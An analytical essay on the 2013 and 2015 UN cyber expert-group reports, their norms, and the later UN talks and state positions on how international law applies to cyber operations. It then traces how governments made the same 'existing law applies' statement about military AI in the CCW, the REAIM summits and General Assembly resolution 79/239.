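# The 2013 and 2015 UN cyber reports as a model for saying that existing law applies to military AI

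## What the UN experts agreed in 2013 and 2015

In June 2013 a UN group of fifteen government experts agreed that international law applies to what states do with computers and networks. In June 2015 a successor group of twenty repeated the point, listed some of the relevant law, and added eleven voluntary norms, which are agreed but not legally binding expectations of how states should behave. These were two of the six Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs) that the UN convened between 2004 and 2021 to study information and communications technologies (ICTs) in international security. "Cyber GGE" is a clearer short name than "GGE" because a different GGE deals with autonomous weapons.

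The central sentence of the 2013 report affirms that existing law covers cyber technology but leaves open how it applies. Governments now make similar statements about military AI, including in General Assembly resolutions, and the cyber reports are the obvious precedent.

### From a proposed weapons ban to an expert group

Russia put the subject on the UN's agenda in 1998 with a ban in mind. In *Letter dated 23 September 1998 from the Permanent Representative*, Sergei Lavrov, then Russia's ambassador to the UN, forwarded a warning from the Russian foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, that "information weapons" might be as destructive as weapons of mass destruction. The attached draft resolution asked governments whether legal regimes were needed to prohibit the most dangerous of these weapons. Tikk, in *Cyber arms control and resilience*, traces the move to Russian wariness of American information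 warfare doctrine. *UN Norms*, a March 2026 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, says more bluntly that Russia wanted to constrain the United States in a military technology where Russia was far behind.

The talk of prohibition had ended by late October, when Russia introduced its draft in the First Committee (the General Assembly's committee for disarmament and international security). The question to governments was now about legal regimes to "secure" information systems and combat crime, according to a press summary (United Nations, 1998). The committee approved the resolution without a vote in early November (United Nations, 1998). The next year's version mentioned only "international principles", according to a summary (United Nations, 1999).

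Cristiano and Broeders (2020), in *Cyber Norms and the United Nations*, describe Russia's 1998 resolution as an attempt to start treaty negotiations, and according to an article in Lawfare, Russia has doggedly pursued a global treaty ever since. Western governments preferred to apply existing law. Gronke and Steinbrecher (2026), in *International law*, a chapter published by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), found the same two camps in the talks of 2021–2025, with the European Union, Australia, Japan and Switzerland among those favouring existing law, and Russia, China, Iran and Cuba among those who wanted new binding rules. The Western preference is partly self-interested. A weapons treaty can ban a capability outright, whereas existing law mostly regulates how a state uses it, so a state with a technical lead gives up less by relying on existing law.

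Both camps could accept an expert group. The General Assembly requests a GGE by resolution, the Secretary-General appoints its members with geographical balance in mind, and they meet for three or four sessions over about a year. If they agree, they submit a report with recommendations. Tikk and Kerttunen (2023), in *International Cybersecurity*, call the format a closed-door negotiation, which is about right, since most of the experts are serving officials. Andrey Krutskikh of Russia and Michele Markoff of the United States sat on all of the first four groups, and Krutskikh chaired the first two. The membership lists show that 30 states had held a seat by the time of the 2015 report. Delerue, in *The Codification of the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations*, counted 38 by 2017, out of 193 UN members. The five permanent members of the Security Council had a seat every time.

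The groups worked by consensus, so a single objector could block a report. The rule makes sense for a body that can only recommend, because advice about restraint in cyberspace is worth little if the United States, Russia or China has voted against it. But it also meant that every sentence had to be acceptable to governments that disagreed about whether the existing law was enough.

The first group met in 2004 and 2005 and produced no report. The official record, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts* (2005), attributes this to "the complexity of the issues involved", and the United Nations' *Developments in the Field of Information and Telecommunications* (2011) adds the newness of the field. A fact sheet, UNODA's *Developments in the Field of Information and Telecommunications* (2019), gives more detail, reporting that the experts had considered whether to discuss the content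 of information or only the infrastructure that carries it. This choice matters because a government that treats information itself as a weapon has a security argument for controlling what its citizens read. RUSI, the only one of these sources to name a country, attributes the failure to American opposition, which is compatible with the other accounts.

The second group did agree, in July 2010, on a very short report. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2010) makes five recommendations: more dialogue on norms, confidence-building measures, exchanges of information on national laws and strategies, help for less developed countries, and a search for common definitions. On law it has two sentences, in paragraph 16. Existing agreements "include norms relevant to the use of ICTs by States", and states could develop additional norms over time. The phrase "international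 law" appears nowhere in the document. (Readers can get the opposite impression from UNIDIR's *GGE recommendations on international law and norms of responsible State behavior* (2019), a handy compilation that prints paragraph 16 under the heading "International Law". The heading is UNIDIR's addition.)

### The 2013 report

The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2013), document A/68/98, states in paragraph 19 that "International law, and in particular the Charter of the United Nations, is applicable". It also calls that law essential to peace and stability and to an open, secure, peaceful and accessible information and communications technology environment. The Charter, the UN's founding treaty of 1945, forbids states to use force against one another except in self-defence or when the Security Council authorises it.

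In paragraph 19, the 2013 experts wrote "applicable" without specifying to what. Readers, including Gronke and Steinbrecher, take it to mean "applicable to state use of ICTs", and the context leaves little room for another reading. The 2015 group added those words in paragraph 28(b) of its own report.

The neighbouring paragraphs are more specific. Under paragraph 20, state sovereignty, and the norms and principles that flow from it, apply to what states do with ICTs and to their jurisdiction over ICT infrastructure on their territory. Paragraph 21 ties security measures to respect for human rights. Paragraph 23 deals with state responsibility, the body of law that determines when a state answers for a breach of its international obligations (an "internationally wrongful act"). It contains three sentences of decreasing strength:

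- States *must* meet their obligations regarding wrongful acts attributable to them.
- States *must not* use proxies, such as hired criminal groups, to commit wrongful acts.
- States *should seek to ensure* that non-state actors do not use their territory for unlawful use of ICTs.

UNODA missed the change from "must" to "should seek to". Its fact sheet says the 2013 group agreed that states "must ensure" non-state actors do not use their territories in this way. That would be a far heavier duty, and no government with a large criminal hacking scene could promise to fulfil it.

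Paragraph 16 contains wording that both camps could accept. It calls the application of norms "derived from existing international law" an essential measure, which is the Western position. It also says that how such norms apply "requires further study" and repeats the 2010 line that additional norms could be developed over time, which leaves room for Russia and China to seek new norms. Paragraph 18 "noted" a draft code of conduct that those two countries had circulated with Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. In UN drafting, "noted" acknowledges a document without committing anyone to its contents.

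The UN experts agreed in 2013 that existing law applies to cyber operations, but they put off nearly every question about what the law requires. Their report does not mention the law of armed conflict, self-defence or countermeasures (otherwise unlawful steps that a state may take to make another state stop a breach). It also does not specify when a cyber operation counts as a use of force, what evidence a state needs before it blames another, or whether espionage is lawful.

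### The eleven norms of 2015

The next group had twenty members and an explicit mandate to study how international law applies. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015), document A/70/174, puts voluntary norms in one section (paragraphs 9 to 15) and international law in another (paragraphs 24 to 29). The 2013 report had covered both in a single section. The eleven norms in the 2015 report are sub-paragraphs (a) to (k) of paragraph 13.

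| Norm | In plain words | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Cooperate on measures that make ICT use more stable and secure, and prevent harmful practices | Cooperation |
| (b) | After an incident, consider all relevant information, including the wider context and the difficulty of identifying the attacker | Care in judging |
| (c) | Do not knowingly let anyone use your territory for internationally wrongful acts with ICTs | Restraint |
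| (d) | Consider how best to exchange information, help one another and prosecute terrorist and criminal use of ICTs | Cooperation |
| (e) | Respect human rights online, including privacy and free expression | Restraint |
| (f) | Do not damage or impair critical infrastructure (with qualifications, discussed below) | Restraint |
| (g) | Protect your own critical infrastructure | Protection |
| (h) | Respond to appropriate requests for help when another state's critical infrastructure is under attack, and to requests to curb attacks coming from your territory | Cooperation |
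| (i) | Take reasonable steps to keep the supply chain for ICT products trustworthy, and try to stop the spread of malicious tools and hidden functions | Protection |
| (j) | Encourage people to report software vulnerabilities responsibly, and share remedies | Cooperation |
| (k) | Do not harm another state's computer emergency response teams, and do not use your own teams to attack | Restraint |

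On this sorting, six of the eleven norms are undertakings to cooperate or protect, and four are restraints. Norm (b) fits neither group well, since it is advice to victims to be careful before accusing anyone. Of the restraints, (c) is in practice a request to police one's territory, and (e) is largely about how a government treats individuals. Only (f) and (k) are direct commitments to leave some target in another country alone.

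Grigsby notes in *The 2015 GGE Report* that *Politico* had already called the UN document a breakthrough because it contained norms that Washington had been promoting. Grigsby was less enthusiastic and pointed out how much of the language was recycled from earlier reports. However, the norms were mostly new as a set, and norm (f) was the one the experts singled out as important in their summary.

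The summary of the 2015 report gives a fairly robust rule that a state should not conduct or knowingly support ICT activity that intentionally damages critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs its use and operation. The operative text in paragraph 13(f) adds the condition that the activity must also be "contrary to its obligations under international law". As adopted, the norm therefore discourages an attack on a power grid or hospital only if the attack is already illegal. It adds no restriction for a state that believes its operation is lawful, say because it is at war and the power station supplies an army base. A government has plenty of room to believe that, since the experts had not settled what the law requires in cyberspace.

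The other qualifiers narrow the norm further. "Knowingly" excludes a government that funds hackers and avoids learning what they hit. "Intentionally" excludes an operation that spreads by accident from its target to a hospital network. The syntax doesn't make clear whether "intentionally" also governs the second half of the norm, on impairing services to the public. "Critical infrastructure" is undefined, and paragraph 16(d) invites states to volunteer their own views of which categories are critical. Malware that a state plants in a foreign grid in peacetime and leaves dormant for later use has damaged nothing yet, and RUSI proposes a new norm to cover it.

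Like norm (f), norm (k) has "knowingly" in front of "support", but it lacks norm (f)'s "contrary to its obligations" clause. Read literally, it means states should spare emergency response teams even when attacking them would be lawful. This seems to conflict with paragraph 10 of the United Nations report, which says the norms are not meant to restrict anything that international law otherwise allows. The two can be reconciled if paragraph 10 is only about legal effect, so that a lawful attack on a response team stays lawful but other states may still hold it against the attacker. On that reading, norm (k) adds an expectation that the law may not contain, while norm (f) mostly does not.

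### What the 2015 report says about law

In the legal section the experts repeated the 2013 sentence and added to it. Paragraph 26 lists the principles of central importance: the sovereign equality of states, the peaceful settlement of disputes, the ban on the threat or use of force, respect for human rights, and non-intervention in other states' internal affairs. Paragraph 28 offers six "non-exhaustive views" on how the law applies. Paragraph 28(e) repeats the ban on using proxies. Under 28(f), which suits any government that expects to be accused, evidence that an attack came from a state's territory or infrastructure may not be enough to attribute it to that state, and those who make accusations should substantiate them.

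In paragraph 28(c), the experts recalled that the Charter "applies in its entirety" and noted an "inherent right of States to take measures" that international law allows and the Charter recognises. This refers indirectly to the right of self-defence against armed attack, which Article 51 of the Charter calls "inherent". The experts used that word without naming self-defence, and added that the matter needed further study.

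Paragraph 28(d) does something similar with international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of war, which governs conduct in armed conflict and binds all sides regardless of who started the fighting. Its rule of distinction requires attackers to target only fighters and military objectives, never civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Necessity permits only the force that a legitimate military purpose requires, and humanity forbids causing suffering beyond that. Precaution requires commanders to take feasible steps to verify targets and spare civilians. In 28(d) the group notes "the established international legal principles", including, "where applicable", humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction. The paragraph does not name IHL or include precaution.

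The four principles in the 2015 report refer to IHL. Necessity and proportionality also limit self-defence, but distinction and humanity have no comparable role outside IHL. According to RUSI, Russia and China argued that a direct reference to the law of armed conflict would legitimise conflict in cyberspace, and they accepted the four principles only in the legal section and without mention of their origin. (RUSI cites the passage as paragraph 29(d), but it is 28(d).) RUSI adds that some Western powers did not mind the impasse, since it did not restrict their freedom of action. The compromise also included the words "where applicable", which let a state accept the passage while holding that the principles never apply to a cyber operation. A cyber GGE first named IHL in 2021, after the 2016–2017 group had failed to agree on a report.

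The objection about legitimising war is legally weak, because IHL regulates armed conflicts that exist, while the UN Charter governs whether a state may start one. *Drawing the Cyber Baseline* (Akande, Coco and de Souza Dias, 2022) points out that the International Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. States had developed most of IHL before nuclear weapons existed, but the Court held that it applied to them, as it does to weapons "of the past, those of the present and those of the future", and nobody took the opinion as encouragement to use nuclear weapons.

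### Where law and voluntary norms overlap

Some conduct appears in both sections, and the clearest case is hackers' use of a state's territory. Under norm (c), in the voluntary section, states should not knowingly allow it. The wording echoes the International Court of Justice's 1949 judgment in *Corfu Channel*, a case about mines in Albanian waters. The judgment described a binding obligation on states not to knowingly allow their territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights, which lawyers call a duty of due diligence. This raises the question of whether the duty is binding or voluntary in cyberspace.

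Israel's deputy attorney general, Roy Schondorf, argued in 2020 that the experts were wise to list the matter among the norms, because it was not yet a binding rule for cyber operations. On this view, a customary rule from the physical world doesn't automatically apply in a new setting, and one has to look for state practice there. Argentina and the United Kingdom have also rejected such a duty for ICTs. Akande and colleagues argue instead that general rules of international law apply to every technology by default, and that anyone who wants an exception has to show that states made one. A policy recommendation cannot cancel a legal duty that covers the same conduct.

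Akande and colleagues seem clearly right on the narrow point that twenty experts cannot abolish any binding duty that exists by also recommending it, and nothing in the United Nations report suggests that they were trying to. But the report does little to show that the duty exists. Paragraph 28(e), in the legal section, returns to the topic and still uses "should seek to ensure", right next to a "must not" about proxies. A government that denies the duty can point to that contrast, which the experts surely noticed when they drafted the sentence.

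### What legal force the reports have

Neither report is a treaty, and the experts described the norms as "recommendations for consideration by States". In paragraph 14 of the 2015 report, they also acknowledged that developing countries may be unable to implement the norms until they acquire the capacity.

The General Assembly then gave both reports wider political backing. It welcomed the 2013 report in resolution 68/243. In December 2015, it welcomed the second report in resolution 70/237 and called on all member states to be guided by it. UNODA describes the adoption of resolution 70/237 as unanimous. Kastelic (2026), in *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour*, states more precisely that the Assembly adopted it without a vote, which means that no state requested one, not that all 193 member states expressly supported the resolution. The Assembly can only make recommendations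 on such matters, so its call did not turn the eleven norms into law.

The legal paragraphs differ because they describe obligations that bind states independently of the reports. The Charter binds states because they joined it, and customary law binds them because it rests on general practice that states accept as law. If Akande and colleagues are right that the law is technology-neutral, paragraph 19 created no obligation in 2013, but it made it much harder for a state to argue in its defence that cyberspace lies outside the law altogether. A lawyer can also cite the reports as evidence of what governments believe the law to be, which helps to prove a customary rule.

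However, that evidence is only as precise as the reports' wording. British experts sat on both groups and accepted in both reports that sovereignty applies to state conduct with ICTs. Yet Akande and colleagues record that in 2018, and again in 2021, the United Kingdom rejected the view that sovereignty is a rule of its own that protects a country's networks against unauthorised intrusion. The UK's position is consistent with both reports.

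## What became of the cyber agreement after 2015

The 25 members of the next cyber GGE were supposed to say more about how international law applies to cyber operations, but the group ended in June 2017 without a report. The whole UN membership has since reaffirmed the 2013 and 2015 texts by consensus several times, but has added little on the questions that split the experts in 2017.

### Why the 2017 group failed

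Delerue traces the failure to paragraph 34 of the draft report, which dealt with self-defence, countermeasures and IHL. The 2015 experts had handled self-defence and IHL without naming either, and had left countermeasures out. This allowed them to finish a report, but it also left governments with different ideas of what they had agreed. Egan (2016), then the US State Department's legal adviser, gave the American government's reading in *International Law and Stability in Cyberspace*, a speech at Berkeley. He said the 2015 group had recognised the right of self-defence under Article 51 of the Charter.

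In 2017 the United States wanted the UN group's report to state the right of self-defence explicitly. Schmitt, in *International Cyber Norms*, names China and Russia as the main opponents of any explicit mention of self-defence or IHL, and says some governments also resisted the text on countermeasures. When the talks collapsed, the American expert, Markoff (2017), accused the holdouts in *Explanation of Position at the Conclusion of the 2016-2017 UN Group* of believing that their states could act in cyberspace without any limits.

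Cuba is the only objecting state whose explanation is public, according to Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized*. Cuba said the draft would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations. It rejected equating malicious ICT use with the "armed attack" that Article 51 requires, and feared that states claiming to be victims would cite the text to justify sanctions or even military force.

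The Cuban position is legally weak because, as Just Security points out, the International Court of Justice's 1996 nuclear weapons opinion applied the rules on self-defence to any use of force, whatever the weapon. But the fear behind the position was reasonable. Nobody had settled how destructive a cyber operation must be to count as an armed attack, or how much evidence the victim needs. A bare statement that the right exists helps a state that can trace an intrusion and hit back much more than it helps Cuba. Likewise, The Cipher Brief's *Geopolitics Eclipses International Law* argues that a weak state can rarely use countermeasures to push a strong one back into compliance by suspending its own obligations.

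ECFR's *The UN GGE is dead* concluded that the format had failed because rules must be binding and violations must have consequences. The title was premature, since one more cyber GGE followed.

### Two rival processes, then one

In December 2018 the General Assembly set up two bodies to study the same subject. A Russian-sponsored resolution, adopted by 119 votes to 46, created an open-ended working group (OEWG), which any UN member could join. An American-sponsored one, adopted by 138 votes to 12, created a sixth GGE. Many governments voted for both. Katherine Getao, one of the experts interviewed in Digital Watch's *Breaking down the OEWG's legacy* (2025), says the open format originated in the 2017 talks and brought in countries from every continent. She also thinks the OEWG's documents are less coherent than the GGE reports.

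Both bodies reached consensus in 2021. The OEWG finished first, with a report that is backed by the full UN membership but contains less on law. Only the GGE's report names IHL. Its paragraph 71(f) notes that this law "applies only in situations of armed conflict", recalls the four principles from 2015, calls for further study of "how and when" they apply, and adds that recalling them "by no means legitimizes or encourages conflict". Russia and China secured the word "only" and the disclaimer, while Western governments secured the explicit reference to IHL. The text still does not explicitly say that a cyber operation during a war must comply with IHL, although that is its natural meaning.

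The second OEWG, which ran from 2021 to 2025, did not go further than that sentence. Thirteen states, among them Brazil, Germany, Mexico and Senegal, drafted a paper on how IHL protects civilians from cyber operations. Gronke and Steinbrecher record that none of the proposed language on IHL entered the second or third annual report, and that Cuba and China still warned in 2025 that such language would militarise cyberspace. The debate nevertheless grew, from 44 interventions on international law in the first session to 73 in the last by their count, and a paper on areas of legal convergence went from five sponsors in 2023 to 21 in 2025.

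Little of this reached the final report, which the OEWG adopted on 11 July 2025. The legal section repeats that international law applies, quotes the Charter on the use of force and the peaceful settlement of disputes, and reproduces the 2021 sentence on IHL. It also reaffirms that state sovereignty applies to what states do with ICTs and to their jurisdiction over ICT infrastructure on their territory, but it does not decide whether sovereignty is a binding rule in its own right. On state responsibility, due diligence and IHL, it adds little more than that states "expressed views, without prejudice to their positions". In RUSI's *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later*, Talita Dias calls the group's legal output a missed opportunity and says its real legacy is the side events and the national positions that governments wrote during the process.

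The OEWG's most solid result was the Global Mechanism, the permanent body that succeeded it. The Mechanism is open to all UN members and works by consensus. It held an organisational session in March 2026 and its first substantive meeting from 20 to 24 July, with Egriselda López of El Salvador in the chair. International law came up on the third day, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. Two thematic groups will work between the annual plenaries, one on emerging threats to critical infrastructure and the other on states' capacity to protect it. In mid-November the chair was still circulating guiding questions for them.

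Neither group is dedicated to law. Russia, Iran, Egypt and Colombia had asked for one that was, while the United States, France and Canada preferred to treat law as a theme running through all the work. A standing group on international law would give states that want a treaty a natural place to list gaps in the law and propose to fill them, which is probably why governments that consider existing law sufficient were reluctant to create one.

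### One break-in, several legal answers

Suppose one state's intelligence service steals an administrator's password, enters another state's foreign ministry network and copies diplomatic messages for a year, without deleting anything or stopping any machine from working. Both governments accept that international law applies to cyber operations. Has the first state broken international law?

Governments don't treat secretly copying files as a use of force. It is also hard to call it unlawful intervention, because it coerces nobody. In its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice described unlawful intervention as requiring coercion over matters that a state is entitled to decide for itself. The remaining possibility is that copying files violates sovereignty, and governments' published positions differ on that.

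- **United Kingdom.** On the view that the attorney general, Jeremy Wright, set out in May 2018, the break-in is a hostile act, and surely a crime under the victim's own law, but it does not violate sovereignty as a rule of international law.
- **France.** In 2019 the Ministry of the Armed Forces declared that a state's cyberattack on French digital systems breaches French sovereignty. Its definition of a cyberattack includes harm to the confidentiality of information, so the break-in is unlawful even though nothing broke.
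- **Canada.** In 2022 the Canadian government accepted that a binding rule exists but tied breaches to the scale and severity of the effects, and said that espionage does not qualify.
- **African Union.** In January 2024 the union, which has 55 members, took the view that any unauthorised access by a state to ICT infrastructure on another's territory is unlawful, with no minimum level of harm.

The answer determines whether the victim may take countermeasures. On the French view, it could take them, for example by disabling the server the intruders used, as long as the step was proportionate. On the British view, it could respond only with measures that are lawful anyway, such as expelling diplomats.

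States with large intelligence services have a reason to like the British answer. *Concluding Observations on Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, written by the chief lawyer of US Cyber Command and a former Pentagon deputy general counsel, dismissed as "overly simplistic" the idea that any prejudicial act on another state's territory is a breach. France spies too, yet its stated rule would prohibit much of what its own services presumably do abroad.

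The OEWG's final report uses wording that all sides can accept. In paragraph 41(e), states agreed that conduct short of force "may, depending on the circumstances" be contrary to "principles" such as sovereignty. France can read this as confirming a rule, and the United Kingdom can stress the words "may" and "principles". Israel, among others, had urged the group not to use its reports to settle the question.

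The disagreement is at least visible now. By Gronke and Steinbrecher's count, 23 states had published national positions when the second OEWG began in December 2021. Twelve more did so during its term, and Belgium and Slovenia followed, for a total of 37 of the UN's 193 members. The African Union and the European Union have also adopted common positions, and the EU says that over a hundred states have now stated a position individually or collectively. A government planning a cyber operation can look up how many of the states it might target would consider it illegal, which it couldn't do in 2015.

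### Four operations against infrastructure

States have not left one another's power stations and networks alone, which makes their legal disagreement matter more. The first case in the table came six months after the 2015 experts, including one from Russia, agreed on norm (f), which discourages attacks on critical infrastructure.

| Operation | Who was blamed | Norms or law cited | What followed |
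|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian power grid, December 2015 | Russia, by Ukraine at once; Russian military intelligence (the GRU), by the UK and US in 2020 | US prosecutors relied on domestic criminal law | EU sanctions and a US indictment of six GRU officers, both in 2020 |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | The Russian military, by the UK, the US and allies in February 2018 | The UK spoke of disregard for Ukrainian sovereignty; the US called the attack reckless and indiscriminate | US sanctions in 2018, then the same EU sanctions and indictment in 2020 |
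| Viasat satellite network, February 2022 | Russia, by the EU, UK, US and others in May 2022 | The EU cited the expectations of responsible behaviour set by all UN members | Public condemnation of a state already under heavy sanctions for invading Ukraine |
| Volt Typhoon, disclosed in May 2023 | China, by the US and its closest intelligence allies | The allies' joint advisories were technical; the US raised the matter at the UN in 2025 | The FBI removed malware from hundreds of American routers; China denied involvement |

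The grid attack cut off about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. It is close to a perfect example of a breach of norm (f), assuming Russia had no lawful basis for it, but American prosecutors charged no one for almost five years. By then the same GRU unit had released NotPetya, which spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world and caused damage usually estimated at about $10 billion. In its statement on NotPetya, Britain accused Russia of disregarding Ukraine's sovereignty, but three months later Wright denied that sovereignty is a rule that a cyber operation can break.

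Viasat is a harder case. About an hour before Russian troops crossed into Ukraine, the attackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, and thousands of German wind turbines lost their remote monitoring. But Ukrainian forces also used the network, and a communications system that serves an army can be a lawful target in war. Norm (f) covers only conduct that is already illegal, so to show a breach, the EU would have had to argue that the invasion made the operation unlawful or that the operation broke IHL. The EU appealed to "expectations" instead, which required neither argument.

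Volt Typhoon is the American name for a group that, according to the US government, has hidden inside American power, water and transport networks so that China could disrupt them in a crisis. Norm (f) doesn't clearly cover this kind of dormant threat. RUSI recounts how the two governments argued about this in the OEWG in February 2025. The Americans condemned the "pre-positioning" as a plan to harm civilians and cause panic. China's delegate asked whether the United States would promise the world that it had never done the same.

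Across the four cases, the time governments took to name a culprit fell from years in the first to under three months for Viasat. Governments were much slower to say which international rule the culprit had broken. When a government names a rule, it invites others to apply that rule to its own operations, and a government that has not decided what the law requires can hardly accuse someone of violating it.

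### Measuring whether states keep the norms

Four famous attacks are a biased sample, because states' decisions not to attack go unreported. Better evidence would require checking compliance across many states, and no body has that job. The nearest equivalent is the National Survey of Implementation, a voluntary questionnaire that the first OEWG endorsed and UNIDIR hosts. Governments report on themselves, so the survey can show whether a country has a response team or a list of its critical infrastructure, but it will not reveal malware that the country has placed in a neighbour's power grid.

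Researchers have measured what states say about cyber operations far more thoroughly than what states do. Dominioni and Persi Paoli (2026), in *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT*, assembled 3,210 statements delivered by states, 912 written statements and 198 working papers from the second OEWG. Their volume traces how the arguments changed but was not designed to test whether cyber operations changed too.

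The OEWG did try to spell out what implementation would involve. Its 2024 annual report included a "voluntary checklist of practical actions" for the eleven norms. The chair submitted the checklist for adoption in 2025, and many delegations supported it, but the group left it out of the final report. Allison Pytlak, also writing in RUSI's collection, says the omission was part of a bargain over the language on new norms. After ten years, UN members still have not agreed on the checklist, even though both it and the norms are voluntary. The Global Mechanism is now supposed to finish it.

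Governments did agree on one practical measure, a directory of officials they can contact during a cyber incident. The UN has run it since May 2024 and tests every six months whether the officials answer.

### High-water mark or slow start

James Lewis, who served as rapporteur to the 2010, 2013 and 2015 groups, has written the most useful short assessment of the record, in the March 2026 commentary for RUSI. He considers the 2015 agreement the high-water mark of UN cyber negotiations, and says the OEWG's final report broke little new ground. (Lewis has some stake in that ranking. An article in The Cipher Brief after the 2017 failure put the peak at 2013.)

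Lewis argues that negotiators reached agreement by leaving out the hardest subjects. UN talks routinely exclude espionage, and they have dealt with offensive operations only in general terms, because no major power will renounce them. No cyberattack has frightened leaders the way the Cuban Missile Crisis did before the big arms control talks. Lewis calls the lack of accountability the main problem for the norms. States have no agreed way to verify compliance, and he thinks an independent inspectorate would be technically difficult and politically unacceptable. Even the checklist was undemanding, with items such as acknowledging receipt of a message.

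More specific promises have not clearly worked better. In 2015 the United States and China pledged not to use hacking to steal commercial secrets for their companies. According to Lewis, the deal collapsed within months, partly because China considered building up its technology base a matter of national security.

In *Two (or Too Many) Cheers for UN Cyber Diplomacy?*, Devanny (2025) is harsher. He finds the norms either self-evident or so routinely flouted that they discredit the exercise, and he thinks pre-positioning in infrastructure was a worse problem in 2025 than when the experts wrote norm (f). He also doubts that the norms reflect what governments believe. They may reflect only what diplomats say, while military and intelligence agencies carry on as before.

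Defenders of the norms can reply that a breach doesn't prove a norm useless. People break laws against theft, but those laws still help deter some thieves and justify punishing others. Lewis himself expects norms to provide a framework for stability in the long run. Victims can also cite the norms when they accuse an attacker. Louise Marie Hurel, in RUSI's 2025 collection, notes that France cited violations of the norms in its first public attribution of a cyber operation, and that Czechia has done the same. The Czech case, from May 2025, resembles the break-in described above. The government accused a Chinese group of spying for years on an unclassified foreign ministry network. It could condemn the intrusion under the UN norms without first proving that espionage violates international law. But it was stretching the norms, since norm (f) is about damage and impairment, and spying causes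 neither.

The other use is in capacity-building, which gives countries the training, money and technical help they lack. To protect its infrastructure and answer foreign requests for help, a government needs an emergency response team and officials who know whom to call. Donors can pay for both. Devanny calls capacity-building arguably the greatest tangible achievement of cyber diplomacy, but warns that the United States and the United Kingdom, two of the largest donors, are cutting back.

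The reply shows that the norms have some effect, but not that they restrain the states with the most capable hackers. Showing that would require a case in which a government had the means and a motive to attack foreign infrastructure and held back because of the norms. Such cases are hard to find even if they exist, because states rarely announce what they decided not to hack. The available evidence suggests that the norms do not restrain these states. Western governments have publicly blamed Russia for one operation after another since 2018, with sanctions and indictments, and the Viasat attack still went ahead.

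## How the same statement came to be made about military AI

By 2019 governments had agreed that existing law covers autonomous weapons, a military use of AI, and they had far less trouble naming international humanitarian law (IHL) than the cyber experts did. They reached the agreement in the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS), which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes autonomous weapons as ones that can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention once someone has activated them. The CCW is part of IHL, so a delegate could hardly object there that a reference to IHL would militarise the subject. Russia and China, which made that objection about cyberspace,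 both belong to the CCW and joined the consensus.

The 2019 text has eleven guiding principles, a number that seems to match the eleven cyber norms only by coincidence. The first repeats a point from the group's 2017 report, that IHL "continues to apply fully to all weapons systems", including LAWS. Another requires humans to keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines".

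But these principles are about weapons, and most military AI is software for other tasks, such as sorting intelligence or planning supply. Even software that proposes targets isn't necessarily a weapon. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that American forces used a system called Maven to help identify targets in Iran between February and April 2026. If people then decide whether to strike, the GGE's mandate doesn't obviously cover the software.

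### The summits and the American declaration

The first statements about military AI in general were made outside the UN. In February 2023 the Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a Call to Action on using military AI in line with international legal obligations. At the summit, the United States also launched its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The final version, from November 2023, states that military use of AI must comply with applicable international law, and in armed conflict with IHL in particular. More than 50 governments endorsed it, but Russia and China did not.

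The second summit, held in Seoul in September 2024, published the Blueprint for Action (REAIM, 2024). Paragraph 7 states that military AI "must be developed, deployed and used in accordance with international law", and lists the UN Charter, IHL and human rights law with the qualifier "as applicable". The word "must" is about conduct, whereas "is applicable" in the 2013 cyber report only describes the law. The Blueprint has no legal force, so its "must" binds states only where existing law already does. As at the first summit, about 60 governments endorsed the text. China sent a delegation but did not endorse it.

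The next meeting was held in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026, according to Vestner and Cleobury's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* (2026). Support shrank there, with only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsing the declaration. Neither the United States nor China endorsed it. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* reports that Washington has also suspended its work on the Political Declaration, though it has not rejected REAIM as it has rejected a role for the UN. Kenya will host a fourth summit in April 2027.

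The table sets out the applicability statements, including the two that the General Assembly adopted.

| Text | Wording on existing law | Support | Who stayed out or voted no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding principles on LAWS, 2019 | IHL "continues to apply fully" to all weapons systems | Consensus of the CCW parties | States outside the CCW |
| REAIM Call to Action, February 2023 | Military AI should be used in line with international legal obligations | About 60 governments | Russia, which was not invited |
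| Political Declaration, November 2023 | Military use of AI must comply with applicable international law | More than 50 governments | Russia and China |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | AI "must be developed, deployed and used in accordance with international law" | About 60 governments | China; Russia, which was not invited |
| Resolution 79/239, December 2024 | International law "applies to matters governed by it" throughout the life cycle of military AI | 165 to 2 in the First Committee, with 6 abstentions | Russia and North Korea |
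| Resolution 80/58, December 2025 | Affirms again that international law applies | 167 to 5 in the Assembly, with 5 abstentions | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States |

### Resolution 79/239 and the 2013 sentence

The General Assembly took up military AI only in 2024, according to UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. The Netherlands and South Korea, which had hosted the first two REAIM summits, introduced the draft resolution. The First Committee approved it by 165 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The United States voted in favor.

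The UN General Assembly made the statement about military AI in the first operative paragraph of resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace* (2024). It affirmed that international law "applies to matters governed by it" at every stage in the life of military AI and of the systems that AI makes possible. The same sentence names the UN Charter, international humanitarian law and human rights law as parts of that law.

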